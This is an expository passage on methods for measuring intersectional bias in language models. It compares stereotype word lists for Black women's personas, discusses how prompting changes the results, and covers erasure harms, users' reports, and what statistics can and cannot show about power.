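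A ready-made list of stereotypes gave a misleading result. It included "tall" and "athletic" as stereotypes of Black people, but GPT-3.5 also used those words to describe white people. By that measure, its white personas contained more stereotypes of Black people than its Black personas did.

The new method finds words that a ready-made list would miss, but it does not show that they are unique to a combination of categories. Black women differ from white people in race and from men in gender, so a word could be on the list because of race alone or gender alone. The paper's main list has 18 significant words for Black women, which readers can compare with its 20-word lists for Black people and for women.

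| Where else the word appears | Words listed for Black women |
|---|---|
| The list for Black people | beautiful, strength, African, braids, curls, coily, resilience, crown, ebony |
| Only the list for women | her, women, natural, beauty, grace |
| Neither list | gravity, prints, twists, coils |

Only four words are on neither of the larger groups' lists, and one of these, "coils", is close to "coiled", which is on the list for Black people. A GPT-4 persona whose hair forms a "gravity-defying halo" shows how "gravity" can come up in a description of a person.

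The overlap can also hide a stereotype of Black women, because a third of the Black personas are women. "Resilience" is on the list for Black people, but Cheng and colleagues found that the models used it mainly for Black women and other women of color. A better test would be to calculate the interaction contrast for how often the word appears.

The results also depend on the prompt. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) repeated the analysis and again found "resilience" and "strength" among the typical words for Black personas. But prompting with names instead of labels, or in an interview format, consistently reduced the share of personas containing such words. The stereotype seems real, but no single percentage describes how often a model uses it.

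### Close reading and the people affected

Counting words does not show what happens to the people in a text. *Who is feared and who is protected?* examines what one model wrote about male and female migrants in several languages. It distinguishes between a migrant who frightens others, a migrant who is afraid, and a migrant whom someone defends against being portrayed as a threat. Passages about all three could contain the word "fear". The paper treats this closer reading of selected outputs as exploratory.

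Researchers also look for what is missing from models' answers. Devinney and colleagues (2024) read stories by language models, looking for identities that the models erased. *Insidious by Design* (2026) reports a study by two women academics in South Africa, one white and one Black. Over about five months, they gave nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot and studied what the answers included and left out. They acknowledge that their sample was too small to be representative. Other readers might notice different absences, since almost any story leaves out most kinds of people.

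Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, try to make such claims easier to check. They ask a researcher to specify what a text erases, where, and what information the text should reflect. The researcher must also describe a better alternative, how the actual text gives the subject less emphasis than that alternative, and which unjust pattern this repeats. For example, a summary that omits people's nationalities does not erase them if the original article never mentioned nationality. Readers may still disagree about what counts as unjust, but they can identify which step they disagree on.

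People who use AI systems can notice harms that researchers did not think to measure. In *I Don’t Trust it, but I Use it*, a study of disabled people's experiences with generative AI, a woman called Ann describes asking ChatGPT for a Christmas picture of Black women with ornaments. It gave her "the same type of black women". Her account cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests measuring how much the people in the pictures vary. According to *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (2026), Lee and Jeon (2024) measured something similar in text and found that models wrote more uniform stories about people with darker skin, particularly women.

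Consulting people outside research may also change the proposed remedies. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* found that only five of 91 research papers recommended regulation, compared with 13 of 28 media sources. Kong suggests that developers of programs like COMPAS talk to defendants, prisoners and social workers as well as judges. The developers might then design a program that identifies what help would keep someone from reoffending. This would require a different outcome variable from the one fairness researchers now compare across groups.

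### Unmeasured and unmeasurable harms

Quantitative researchers can accept much of this criticism without giving up their methods. Ovalle and colleagues do not reject subgroup fairness, and Kong calls equal rates among combined groups "a step forward". Statistical methods can also find patterns across far more text than anyone could read. For example, *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* reports "halo effects" in English around powerful combined groups, especially those of high social class.

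Theorists can also use measurements to correct their claims. Kong applies Crenshaw's phrase "greater than the sum" to the errors that face analysis programs made on Black women. For some of the programs, the errors exceed the combined effects of race and gender only if those effects are added instead of multiplied, so Kong needs to specify which scale the claim uses.

A study can also be useful to people who lack power without analyzing power. Ovalle and colleagues classify *Gender Shades* as a study of subgroups rather than intersectionality, but *Gender Shades* exposed errors on darker-skinned women that all three companies soon reduced.

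Many of the harms that critics describe could be measured but have not been. Shieh and colleagues were able to count missing characters once they stopped naming identities in the prompt. An airport could add a nonbinary option to its scanners and then compare false alarms, although it could not recover that information from old records. A shelter could record whom it turns away and why.

Power is also partly measurable. Ovalle and colleagues cite Kasy and Abebe, who ask who gets to choose an algorithm's objective. An investigator could answer that from contracts and interviews, though the answer would not be a rate. But outcome data could not settle Bernstein's claim that the combined category comes first in the order of explanation. Data also cannot determine how many Black women a philosophy department ought to admit, though they can show how many applied and what happened to them.
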